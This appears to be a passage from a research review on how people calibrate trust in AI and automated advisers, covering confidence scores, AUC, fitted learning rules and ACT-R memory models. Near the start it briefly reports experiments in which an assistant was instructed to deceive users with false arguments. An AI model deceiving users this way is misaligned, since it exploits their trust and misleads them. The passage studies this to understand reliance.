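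At the first disagreement, before either kind of adviser had a track record, reliance was 83 per cent on the model and 50 per cent on human advisers. Across the experiments, people seem to have started with high trust and lost it when feedback exposed errors, a pattern that writers on automation have long described. This explains why missing feedback matters so much for chatbots, since without it nothing lowers users' initial trust.

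Knowledge of the subject offers some protection against false arguments. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last questions from all four experiments, people who had been 90 per cent confident in their own answer were about 17 points more likely to yield to a true argument than to a false one. At 50 per cent confidence, the difference was about one point. According to research reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confident people also ask other people for less advice, so the people most likely to seek an argument are also the least likely to resist a false one.

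An assistant instructed to deceive is an extreme case. Ordinary assistants make unintentional errors, usually mixed with many right answers, and may hedge or contradict themselves when they are unsure. The experiments therefore show how badly calibration can fail but do not establish how badly it usually fails.

### Confidence scores

If prose conveys little of the information a model has about its own errors, an obvious remedy is to display the model's confidence separately, as a number or label. Experiments on such scores have produced seemingly contradictory results.

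In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a scripted "AI", labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The suggestions were right on ten puzzles. In a pilot study, unaided people were right about 26 per cent of the time.

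People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first answer to their last with calibrated confidence labels, and by 2 points with miscalibrated ones. People tended to reject correct suggestions labeled low-confidence and accept wrong ones labeled high-confidence.

"Calibrated" normally describes a whole set of confidence scores, but Fregosi and colleagues apply it to single answers. They call an answer calibrated if it was right and labelled high confidence or wrong and labelled low confidence, as in eight puzzles, and miscalibrated if it was right and labelled low or wrong and labelled high, as in seven. The same people saw both kinds in one sitting, so the study compares labels that always indicated correctly whether the answer was right with labels that always misled.

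The high and low confidence labels were right on only 8 of the 15 puzzles, so they deserved almost no attention. Anyone who adopts high-confidence suggestions and ignores the rest will do well on those eight puzzles and badly on the other seven. The experiment shows that people use labels in roughly this way even when the labels are this unreliable. It doesn't show that a well-calibrated product would raise accuracy by 20 points. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the gap in accuracy between the two sets.

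Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, held an AI's accuracy fixed and varied how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this separation metacognitive sensitivity and measure it by AUC. If a model's scores are all too high, a developer can correct its calibration by rescaling them, but rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged and so can't improve the AUC.

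Their mathematical model shows what sensitivity is worth to an ideal user. Let *h* be the person's own accuracy, *a* the AI's, and *d* the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a suitable scale. The ideal user keeps their own answer when the AI's confidence is below a switch point and adopts the AI's answer above it. The switch point is where the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person. Then:

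final accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit a)/d − d/2

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first part of the sum covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they adopt a correct answer from the AI. The AUC equals Φ(d/√2).

To test the idea, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. People answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, revised their answer, and learned the correct colour. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for 55 per cent, the average unaided accuracy.

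| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People alone | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did better the more sensitive the AI's confidence was, and came within a few points of the ideal. They could slightly exceed it because the calculation treats all their own answers as equally reliable, but they knew some were stronger than others. An AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time helped them more than one that was right 66 per cent of the time with an AUC of 0.89. The less accurate AI's confidence showed almost perfectly which of its answers were wrong, so people could rely on their own eyes for those.

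By contrast, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no overall benefit from confidence information. Their 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. An aid recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right, which exactly matched the aid's accuracy in the experiment. All students got feedback after every mission.

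Students who saw the confidence labels accepted 89 per cent of correct recommendations and rejected 72 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 88 and 73 per cent for students who did not see them. The labels did affect decisions, however. Students accepted more correct recommendations when the advice was labelled "highly confident" rather than "somewhat confident" (91 against 87 per cent), but rejected fewer wrong ones (64 against 74 per cent). The labels made students more or less likely to accept advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad, and the increases and decreases in acceptance cancelled out.

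Each student completed half the missions with a more transparent display, which showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. This display raised acceptance of correct advice from about 86 to 91 per cent, sped up decisions and slightly increased trust ratings. Rejection of wrong advice barely changed, at 72 and 73 per cent. This is surprising because the display exposed the aid's errors. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that greater transparency may also lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice.

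### Why the same kind of score helps in one study and not in another

Much of the disagreement disappears when the scores are compared by AUC, the chance that a right answer is scored above a wrong one, counting ties as half. Fregosi and colleagues' labels separated right from wrong perfectly in the calibrated cases, an AUC of 1, and had an AUC of 0 in the miscalibrated cases. The labels in the vehicle task were perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but their AUC was only 0.70. In the dot task, a score with an AUC of 0.76 improved people's final accuracy by just 2 points over a useless score, so a small effect in the vehicle task is unsurprising.

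The experiments also compared different things. Fregosi and colleagues measured the change from people's unaided answers, so their 20 points include the benefit of the suggestion itself. Tatasciore and colleagues gave everyone the recommendation and varied only the label. A designer deciding whether to add a score to an existing assistant needs this second comparison.

A confidence score is also useful only if it changes what a person should do. In training, the students in the vehicle task chose correctly on about 83 per cent of missions without the aid. Someone who copied all the high-confidence advice and worked out the rest alone would be right about 86.5 per cent of the time, a gain of 3.5 points. With the recommendations but no confidence labels, students already reached about 84 per cent. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter,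 in which confidence information did reduce overreliance. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so it made sense to reject it, whereas in the vehicle task it was still right more often than not.

The opposite problem arises when people know too little. In Steyvers and colleagues' work, readers formed better beliefs from matched hedges but could not improve on the model's answers. In Li and Steyvers' formula, sensitivity also doesn't help a person who can only guess, because that person should always follow the AI. Such a person could still benefit if doubt led them to look something up or ask an expert, but these experiments did not offer those options.

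Time pressure may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms outperformed plain ones in experiments where people had a second task. Someone who doesn't have time to check every recommendation needs help deciding which ones to check. The students in their own study had up to 25 seconds for each mission and no second task. The experiments also differ in whether people could learn from feedback how much to rely on a given score.

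The quality of language models' confidence scores limits how much users can gain from them. Yona and colleagues report that in published studies of factual questions, the AUC of models' confidence mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. If a model is right 66 per cent of the time and a person 55 per cent, the formula gives an ideal user, who gives the score exactly the weight it deserves, an accuracy of 69 per cent at an AUC of 0.70 and 74 per cent at 0.85. This is 3 to 8 percentage points better than accepting every answer.

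## Learning models fitted to people's accuracy estimates

In the vessel experiments, students' estimates moved gradually towards the aid's true accuracy and also jumped after each right or wrong recommendation. Several verbal explanations could fit that pattern. A computational model can be tested in more detail because it uses the exact sequence of right and wrong recommendations that one student saw to predict each of that student's 120 or 160 estimates, which researchers can then compare with the real ones.

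### What a model needs

The input is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each correct recommendation. A learning rule turns the list so far into a *latent belief*, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. The model also needs *response noise*, because people's slider responses vary even when their belief is the same. For every rule, Strickland and colleagues modelled this noise as a bell curve centred on the latent belief and cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, with a spread σ that they estimated for each student.

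They then searched, student by student, for the parameter values that made the observed answers most probable. A rule with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, even if the extra ones only chase accidents in the data. To allow for this, they compared rules by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of answers and *L* the probability of those answers under the best parameter values. A lower score is better. With 160 answers, each extra parameter adds ln(160), or about 5 points, to the score, so a rule with two more parameters than another must offset about 10 points per student through better fit. A difference of *D* points between two rules corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2) to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring one.

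### The learning rules

Wang, Zhang and Yang's 2018 model treats the aid's accuracy as a fixed, unknown number. The person starts as if they had already seen *p* correct recommendations and *q* wrong ones, and then counts:

belief = (p + number right) / (p + q + number right + number wrong)

This is the mean of a beta distribution, and the model is called *beta-binomial*. It is the correct Bayesian calculation if the aid never changes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, took a similar Bayesian approach to trust in robots. The formula can also be written as a step from the old belief to the new one, where *m* is p + q plus the number of cases seen so far:

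new belief = old belief + (result − old belief) / (m + 1)

Since *m* grows with every case, each new result counts for less than it would have earlier. The order of the results does not affect the final belief.

The *delta rule* has the same form, but its step never shrinks:

new belief = old belief + α × (result − old belief)

The learning rate α is the fixed fraction called *k* in the earlier discussion of trust after failures. Under this rule, the belief is a weighted average of past results, in which a result from *i* cases ago has the weight α(1 − α)^i. The latest 14 cases carry about half of the total weight when α is 0.05, while the latest two carry 64 per cent when α is 0.4.

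A low learning rate keeps the belief stable but slow to react when the aid changes, while a high rate makes it quick to react but less stable. The *two-kernel delta rule* combines a slow learner and a fast learner that start from the same belief and update on the same results. In this model, the person normally reports the slow learner's estimate but switches to the fast learner's when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large gap suggests that the aid has changed.

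Suppose both learners' estimates start at 0.80, the slow rate is 0.05, the fast rate is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.2. When the aid makes an error, the slow estimate drops by 0.05 × 0.80 to 0.76, and the fast one by 0.4 × 0.80 to 0.48. The gap of 0.28 exceeds the threshold, so the person answers with the fast estimate, 0.48. If the aid is right the next time, the slow estimate rises to 0.77 and the fast one to 0.69. The gap is now only 0.08, so the person answers with the slow estimate, 0.77.

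| | Slow learner | Fast learner | Two-kernel answer | Beta-binomial, 10 cases behind it | Beta-binomial, 50 cases behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After an error | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| After a success | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| After another success | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The beta-binomial model's estimates barely change, and after 150 cases an error would lower them only from 0.80 to 0.795. No choice of *p* and *q* would let the hundredth case change the estimate much, because after 99 cases a new result can shift it by at most 0.01.

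In *memory-sampling* models, people answer from remembered cases instead of keeping a running estimate. In one version, the person recalls a single past case, more often a recent one, and answers near 100 per cent if the aid was right that time and near 0 if it was wrong. Occasionally the person falls back on their initial belief instead. If the chances of recalling each case equal the delta rule's weights, the average answer is the same as under the delta rule, but individual answers vary much more. In another version, the person recalls either the last case or the average of all past cases. In a third version, called contingent sampling, the person looks for earlier moments when the last few results were the same as now and recalls what came next.

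Gallistel and colleagues' 2014 change-point model follows the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In the model, a person keeps the same estimate of the aid's accuracy until the evidence against it passes a threshold. Then they test whether the aid changed at some point in the past. If it did, they make a new estimate using only what happened after that point. If it didn't, they test whether they were wrong about the last change they detected, and they may drop it.

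Suppose a person has seen 36 correct recommendations out of 40 and then sees five errors in the next ten. Those ten results are about 165 times as probable from an aid that is right half the time as from one that is right 90 per cent of the time. A person following this model would probably conclude that the aid had changed and lower their estimate of its accuracy from nearly 90 per cent to about 50 in one step. Fewer errors might not have changed their estimate at all.

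### Which rule fits the vessel experiments

Strickland and colleagues fitted these rules, and a baseline in which the student never learns, to the answers of 240 students in eight conditions. The two-kernel rule had the lowest total BIC in seven conditions. In the eighth, where the aid's accuracy began at 55 per cent and switched repeatedly, the rule based on recalling single cases did better, but the two-kernel rule came first when one student with an odd pattern of answers was excluded.

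The table shows how much better the two-kernel rule fit than the single delta rule in each condition. For students with one clearly best model, it also shows how often that model was the two-kernel rule and how often it was the no-learning baseline.

| Condition | BIC lead over single delta rule | Students won by two-kernel rule | Students won by no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 342 | 42% | 21% |
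| 60%, then 75% | 226 | 37% | 30% |
| 95% and 55% alternating, high first | 449 | 37% | 7% |
| 95% and 55% alternating, low first | 213 | 22% | 17% |
| Constant 75% | 387 | 26% | 13% |
| Drop from 90% to 30% and back | 335 | 17% | 4% |
| Drop from 90% to 50% and back | 375 | 48% | 26% |
| Drop from 90% to 70% and back | 87 | 21% | 47% |

With about 30 students per condition, a lead of 342 points is about 11 points per student, after the penalty of about 10 points for the two extra parameters. The single delta rule fails because it has to fit both the reaction to the latest result and the slower movement of the estimates with one learning rate. Its best-fitting version reacted too weakly to the latest result, and when Strickland and colleagues raised the rate to match that reaction, the model predicted the slower movement incorrectly.

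The estimated rates also explain, without assuming any distrust of machines, why the students' estimates did not catch up with the aid's accuracy. The average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across conditions. In a phase of 40 ships, a slow learner with a rate of 0.03 closes about 70 per cent of the gap between their estimate and the aid's new accuracy, and one with a rate of 0.01 closes only a third.

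The average student was less responsive to errors than the worked example above suggests. In the group that began with an aid that was 90 per cent accurate, the slow rate averaged 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. With these values, if both beliefs start at 0.80, one error opens a gap of only 0.26, which is below the threshold, so the answer hardly changes. A second error in a row would lower the answer to 0.34. The students' settings varied widely, so these averages may not describe any one student.

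The beta-binomial model did worse than assuming that students learned nothing in two conditions, the one with constant accuracy and the one with the smallest drop. It was the best model for at most 9 per cent of the clearly classified students in any condition. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that it described some participants reasonably well, but that others changed their estimates faster than it allows.

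Contingent sampling ranked last in every comparison because it predicted the wrong response to errors. The aid was slightly more likely to be right just after an error, so someone who remembered what had followed earlier errors would have raised their estimate after a new one, but the students lowered theirs.

### How much the averages hide

The two-kernel rule won seven of the eight conditions, but averaged over all eight, it best described only 31 per cent of the clearly classified students. In the group whose aid fell to 30 per cent accuracy, the single delta rule best described more students (22 per cent) than the two-kernel rule did (17 per cent), although the two-kernel rule had the better total. A rule can have the better total because it fits a few people much better.

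Strickland and colleagues counted a student as "clearly classified" if the best model was favoured over the next best by odds of 3.2 to 1. This threshold is also fairly low, since it requires a BIC difference of only about 2.3 points. Seventeen per cent of students did not meet it.

The rest were spread over the other rules. The change-point model fitted best for 37 per cent of classified students in one of the alternating conditions, where the aid did change in sudden steps. Those students reacted little to the latest result. The two sampling models that favour recent cases together fitted best for between none and 43 per cent, but their predictions did not look much like those students' answers.

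Strickland and colleagues report that the no-learning model fitted best for 7 to 47 per cent of students across conditions, though their table shows 4 per cent in one condition. The share was largest in the group whose aid dipped from 90 to 70 per cent accuracy and then recovered. These students had been told to expect 90 per cent and had little to learn, so a steady answer was sensible. In other groups, a flat series of answers may just mean that a student was bored, and the model's fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

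The estimated starting beliefs give little support to the popular claim that people expect automation to be perfect. The group averages lay between 0.58 and 0.84, none of them near 1, and even students who had read that the aid was 90 per cent accurate averaged only 0.77 to 0.84. However, the estimates evidently reflect some early learning as well as prior expectations, since two groups that differed only in the results they were about to see averaged 0.58 and 0.78.

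### Answers that don't move

The way an experimenter collects answers can favour one learning rule over another, because the rule describes beliefs but the data are answers. Gallistel and colleagues had good grounds for their change-point model, because their participants, who tracked a changing probability over thousands of trials, left their estimates alone for long stretches and then moved them in steps. But the slider stayed where the participant had left it, so repeating an answer took one click, while changing it meant going back to the slider and dragging it.

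Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2020), in *Further perceptions of probability*, compared updating rules on eight datasets from three laboratories and found that trial-by-trial updating described people better than stepwise updating in every dataset. To test the slider's effect directly, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) had 60 people watch 2,000 draws from a box of red and blue rings and estimate the proportion of blue rings after each draw. The proportion rose and fell smoothly. Half the participants had to drag the slider to change their answer, while for the others it followed the mouse. Half of each group knew that the contents of the box might change.

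| | Average draws between changes of answer | Average distance from the true proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of changes, easy slider | 8 | 28 points |
| Not told of changes, effortful slider | 40 | 31 points |
| Told of changes, easy slider | 5 | 26 points |
| Told of changes, effortful slider | 10 | 16 points |

The accurate, stepwise pattern of the earlier experiments appeared only in the last group, which had the same instructions and slider as Gallistel's participants. People seem to update a private estimate more often than they report it. In the vessel experiments, by contrast, the slider returned to 50 before every answer, so students had to move it even to repeat their previous answer. Strickland and colleagues note that this may be why the delta rules fit their data so well.

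Unreported updating also complicates a recent finding about AI assistants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a scripted AI that was right on 30 per cent of grammar questions, 60 per cent of travel plans and 90 per cent of questions about pictures. In each of the ten trials per task, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, saw whether it was right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

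To work out how far each person should revise their accuracy estimate, the researchers asked in advance what the estimate would be after one success and after one failure. Someone at 80 per cent who says a success would take them to 82 is revising as if they had already seen nine cases, and to be consistent should say a failure would take them to 72. The researchers used these implied numbers of earlier cases as the prior strengths in the beta-binomial formula. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribed.

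These people reacted less to single results than a Bayesian would, while people in the vessel experiments reacted more. The same learner could do both. If a person's prior is worth ten cases, a Bayesian moves the estimate 1/11 of the way towards the result on the first trial and 1/20 of the way on the tenth, with an average of 6.7 per cent over the ten trials. Half of that is 3.3 per cent, which is well within the range of slow rates in the vessel experiments. Someone with a fixed rate of 3.3 per cent would react less than the Bayesian for the first 20 cases and more after that. The tasks were so different that the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to say how many cases people have seen when calling them conservative or volatile.

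In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67 per cent of the changes in people's estimates were exactly zero. Across all the trajectories they analysed, estimates moved 0.49 points for each point the formula prescribed, compared with 0.95 points on trials where the estimate changed.

Biswas and colleagues rightly warn against reading this pattern as near-perfect learning interrupted by laziness. An unchanged answer could reflect an unchanged belief, a change too small to report, or fatigue. For example, a person might learn at half the Bayesian rate and round every answer to the nearest ten. When Bayes' rule calls for a 6-point change, their belief moves by 3. Their rounded answer then stays the same on about seven trials in ten and jumps by 10 on the other three. If we look only at the jumps, this slow learner appears to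 overreact.

Every learning rule needs a starting value, and participants' starting estimates were related to their final estimates on the previous task. Those who ended one task 10 points more optimistic about the AI began the next about 3 to 4 points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, since the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same each time, and a system that is good at one kind of question may well be good at another.

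### Can noise look like underestimation?

If the aid's accuracy stays constant, each of the learning rules above eventually brings the belief close to it. Yet people who report estimates that are too low for good aids may keep doing so throughout the experiment. Part of the reason could be how people convert their beliefs into the estimates they report.

Suppose a person believes, correctly, that an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and that their answers scatter around 90 with a standard deviation of 20 points. Because the scale stops at 100, this scatter lowers the mean. For a bell curve centred on μ with spread σ and cut off at 1, the mean answer is approximately:

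mean answer = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (1 − μ)/σ

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the share of the curve below *z*. (The lower end of the scale matters only for low beliefs.) Here *z* is 0.5, φ is 0.352 and Φ is 0.691, so the mean answer is 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.509, or about 0.80. An experimenter would record an underestimate of 10 points from a person whose belief is exactly right.

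| Latent belief | Mean answer, noise of 0.14 | Mean answer, noise of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The noise shifts the mean answer and also makes it rise more slowly with belief. With the larger noise, the mean answer rises by only 0.63 points for each point of belief between 0.70 and 0.90. The noise also makes people slightly overestimate poor aids, so even people with perfect beliefs would show the familiar pattern of high estimates for poor aids and low estimates for good ones.

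It is uncertain how much of the real underestimation comes from this. In the vessel experiments, the average noise ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across groups and was 0.14 in several of them. With noise of 0.14, people underestimate an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time by about 6 points, and with noise of 0.10, by 3. The effect also depends on what people do at the end of the scale. If a person whose hand drifts past 100 leaves the slider at the end, the mean answer with noise of 0.20 is 0.86 instead of 0.80, and many answers fall at exactly 100.

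The slider's default position is an alternative explanation. If a student always moves the slider only three quarters of the way from 50 to what they believe, they will report a belief of 90 as 80 and a belief of 30 as 35. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that their slider may have shifted answers towards the middle in this way.

People might also distort the probabilities themselves. Research on gambles has often found that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. A common description makes the distorted value a straight line on the scale of log odds:

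logit(distorted belief) = b + w × logit(belief)

As before, logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). With *b* at 0 and *w* at 0.63, a belief of 0.90 is again reported as 0.80. As a check, Strickland and colleagues added this distortion to their models and refitted them. The two-kernel rule still ranked first and the single delta rule second, and together they were the best-fitting models for more students than before. The check was incomplete because the extra parameters didn't make sense for the no-learning model or the model that recalls single cases, and because some of the fits had problems. It suggests that the ranking of learning rules holds even if people's answers are distorted, but it doesn't establish why good aids get low estimates.

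Mean answers can't settle that either, since noise, a slider that people don't move far enough and distorted odds can all produce the same mean of 80 per cent. The spread of the answers could help. If the cause were noise cut off at the end of the scale, the most common answer would still be 90, with a long tail below it. With either of the other two causes, the whole cluster would move down to about 80. Researchers who already have trial-by-trial estimates could check this without a new experiment. Until somebody does, finding that people underestimate a 90 per cent aid by 5 points is weak evidence that they hold a false belief about it.

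### Learning to read a confidence score

In the vessel task, the aid's errors were unrelated to the ship's features, so students had only one error rate to learn. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and these scores are often consistently too high or too low. Users need to learn how often such a system is right when it reports 70 per cent confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, March 2026) presents an experiment and a learning model on this problem.

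The 200 participants, recruited online, each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. They judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was. Because the colours were equally common and the AI was right exactly half the time, participants could not do better than chance by studying the dots or by always answering "right". They had to learn how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

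The AI had four versions. In the standard version, a confidence score above 50 per cent usually meant that the AI was right. The overconfident version's scores were shifted upwards, so the best dividing line between right and wrong answers was about 75 per cent, and the underconfident version's were shifted downwards, with a line at about 25 per cent. The reversed version was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

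| AI | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials | Baseline trust *b*, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 0.61 → 0.27 |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 0.62 → −1.9 |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 0.57 → 2.5 |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 0.60 → 0.45 |

By the end, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. Li and Steyvers' model of how they managed this uses the same straight line in log odds, this time as the thing people learn. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* the person's belief that this answer is right:

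logit(v) = b + w × logit(c)

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, the log odds a person gives to an answer with a score of 50 per cent. The slope *w* is sensitivity, or how much the person makes of differences between scores. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × logit(c)

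This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule from research on animal conditioning, which applies the delta rule to two quantities at once, *b* and *w*. Each has one learning rate for trials on which the AI was right and another for trials on which it was wrong. These four rates and the two starting values make six parameters per person.

For example, a person might start with *b* and *w* both at 0.6 and work with the overconfident AI. The AI gives an answer with a score of 70 per cent, and the person puts its chance of being right at 75 per cent, but the answer is wrong. With the average learning rates for this condition after an error (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), *b* falls to 0.25 and *w* to 0.57. This single error lowers the person's belief in answers at every level of confidence. Their belief falls from 75 to 68 per cent for an answer with a score of 70 per cent, and from 65 to 56 per cent for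 one with a score of 50 per cent.

Over 50 trials, baseline trust changed sharply, falling with the overconfident AI and rising with the underconfident one, as it should. Sensitivity rose from around 0.5 to almost 3 with every AI except the reversed one, where it fell from 0.59 to −1.2. The fitted values imply that, before any feedback, people read a score of 90 per cent as 89, 50 as 65 and 10 as 29. A chatbot user who never finds out which answers were wrong would have no reason to stop reading low scores as higher than they are.

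Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they got no more than 60 per cent right over the last 20 trials. Non-learners made up 44 per cent of the group with the reversed AI and under 15 per cent of each of the other groups. In the reversed-AI group, the non-learners' average sensitivity at the end was almost exactly zero, so as a group they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. Their fitted learning rates for *w* were very low, about a thirtieth of the learners' rate after an error. These rates describe their failure to learn but don't explain it, and the reason is still unknown.

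### How far the confidence model can be trusted

The model agreed with people's decisions on 75 per cent of trials, which Li and Steyvers compare with 50 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline. Participants' own accuracy rose from an average of 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 83 per cent in the last ten, so a fixed rule with the right dividing line would have agreed with them on perhaps 70 per cent of trials. The model also reproduces the course of learning in all four groups, which is further evidence for it. But Li and Steyvers report no comparison with rival rules like the one Strickland and colleagues ran, and a two-kernel or change-point version might do as well or better.

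The model also assumes that a person who is 80 per cent sure the AI is right will say "right" on 80 per cent of such trials. Many people would say it every time, since that earns the most, and the model's estimate of their confidence would then be close to 100 per cent. Some of the rise in *w* could therefore come from people giving the answer they think likelier more consistently as the task went on, with no change in how they read the scores. Asking for a percentage on some trials would separate the two explanations, but it would bring back the slider.

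Li and Steyvers also found that learning rates differed after right and wrong answers, and they suggest that people give priority to the most informative errors, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI. The experiment contained few such mistakes. Given the overconfident AI's settings, the scores for its wrong answers were centred on 50 per cent, and only about one in 70 would have been 80 per cent or more. At a score of 50 per cent, logit(c) is zero, so *w* does not change, whatever its learning rate. The very low learning rate for *w* after this AI's wrong answers (0.05, against 0.55 after its right ones) is therefore based on trials that provided little information about it. The learning rate after the underconfident AI's right answers has the same limitation.

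The greatest limit on applying the result is that the scores were far more informative than a real model's. Someone who knew the settings could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the scores' AUC was above 0.99, compared with the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report for language models. Even the "standard" AI was not well calibrated in the ordinary sense, because answers it gave with 70 per cent confidence were right more than 99 per cent of the time. A real model's scores for right and wrong answers overlap more, so people would learn far less from each result about which scores to trust, and 50 trials might teach them little.

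Participants also had immediate feedback, a single session and no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's, all of which Li and Steyvers name as limitations. Still, within about nine minutes, and paid a cent per correct answer, most people learned to correct for a bias in an unfamiliar AI's scores when the bias ran in a consistent direction. A developer who can't fully correct a model's overconfidence could reasonably hope that regular users will adjust, provided they find out fairly soon which answers were wrong.

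## Memory and reward models built in the ACT-R architecture

The learning rules fitted to the vessel experiments treat the record of an aid's right and wrong recommendations as given, which was reasonable because a screen showed the correct answer after every ship. In ordinary use, people often find out whether an aid was right only if they choose to use it, so their choices affect the record they learn from. A model of ordinary use therefore has to simulate these choices as well as people's estimates of the aid's reliability.

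ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a computer simulation of human cognition that the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements and memory, and a set of if–then rules that coordinates them. A researcher who models a new task writes the rules and decides what goes into memory, but the mechanisms stay the same. Many of the constants in these mechanisms, such as the 50 milliseconds it takes to apply one rule, come from earlier experiments on other tasks.

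An ACT-R model performs the task itself, so it has to wait for slow cues, lose time after wrong ones and learn from the results. One set of parameters has to produce its choices, timing and estimates, whereas a curve fitted to trust ratings only has to come close to the ratings. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this kind of model with an influential mathematical theory by Gao and Lee, in which reliance depends on the balance between trust in the automation and self-confidence. That theory applies to many situations but contains no task knowledge, so it can't predict how well a person will perform. An ACT-R model can, and so it can be wrong in more ways, although the modeler still has some freedom in choosing the rules and the starting memories.

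### From stored experiences to an estimate

In *instance-based learning*, people decide by recalling similar past experiences, each stored as an *instance* that combines the cues, the choice and the outcome. Every instance has an *activation*, which measures how available it is:

activation = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …) + noise

Each *t* is the time since one occurrence of the experience, and *d* is the decay rate, normally 0.5. Repeating an experience adds a term and raises the activation, which then falls over time.

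The model then adjusts the activation for how well the instance fits the present situation:

match = activation + MP × (sum of the similarities between past and present cues)

Similarity runs from 0 for identical cues to −1 for the most different ones, and the mismatch penalty *MP* is normally 1. The match determines the probability of retrieving that instance:

P(i) = e^(match of i / τ) / (sum of e^(match / τ) over all instances)

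The temperature τ sets how strongly retrieval favours the best matches. The model blends memories, rather than using only one, into the value *V* that minimises the sum of P(i) × (V − outcome of i)². This *blended value* is the average outcome weighted by retrieval probability. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, it is an estimate of the aid's reliability.

In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues (2022) set the temperature to 1 in a model of this kind for train dispatchers, but they had not yet tested the model on people. Suppose a person has used an aid five times, at equal intervals and with the same cues, and it failed once. With a temperature of 1, a decay of 0.5 and no noise, the weights are as follows.

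| Uses ago | Activation | Relative weight | Retrieval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (latest) | 0 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 2 | −0.35 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 3 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 18% |
| 4 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 5 (oldest) | −0.80 | 0.45 | 14% |

The estimate is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 if the latest use was the failure, and 0.86 if the oldest was. Simple counting would give 0.80 in both cases.

The model therefore produces a recency effect without any special reaction to failure. The effect shrinks with experience, which it does not do under the delta rule, but it never disappears. After 143 uses, the latest result has about 4 per cent of the weight, compared with 0.7 per cent under simple counting.

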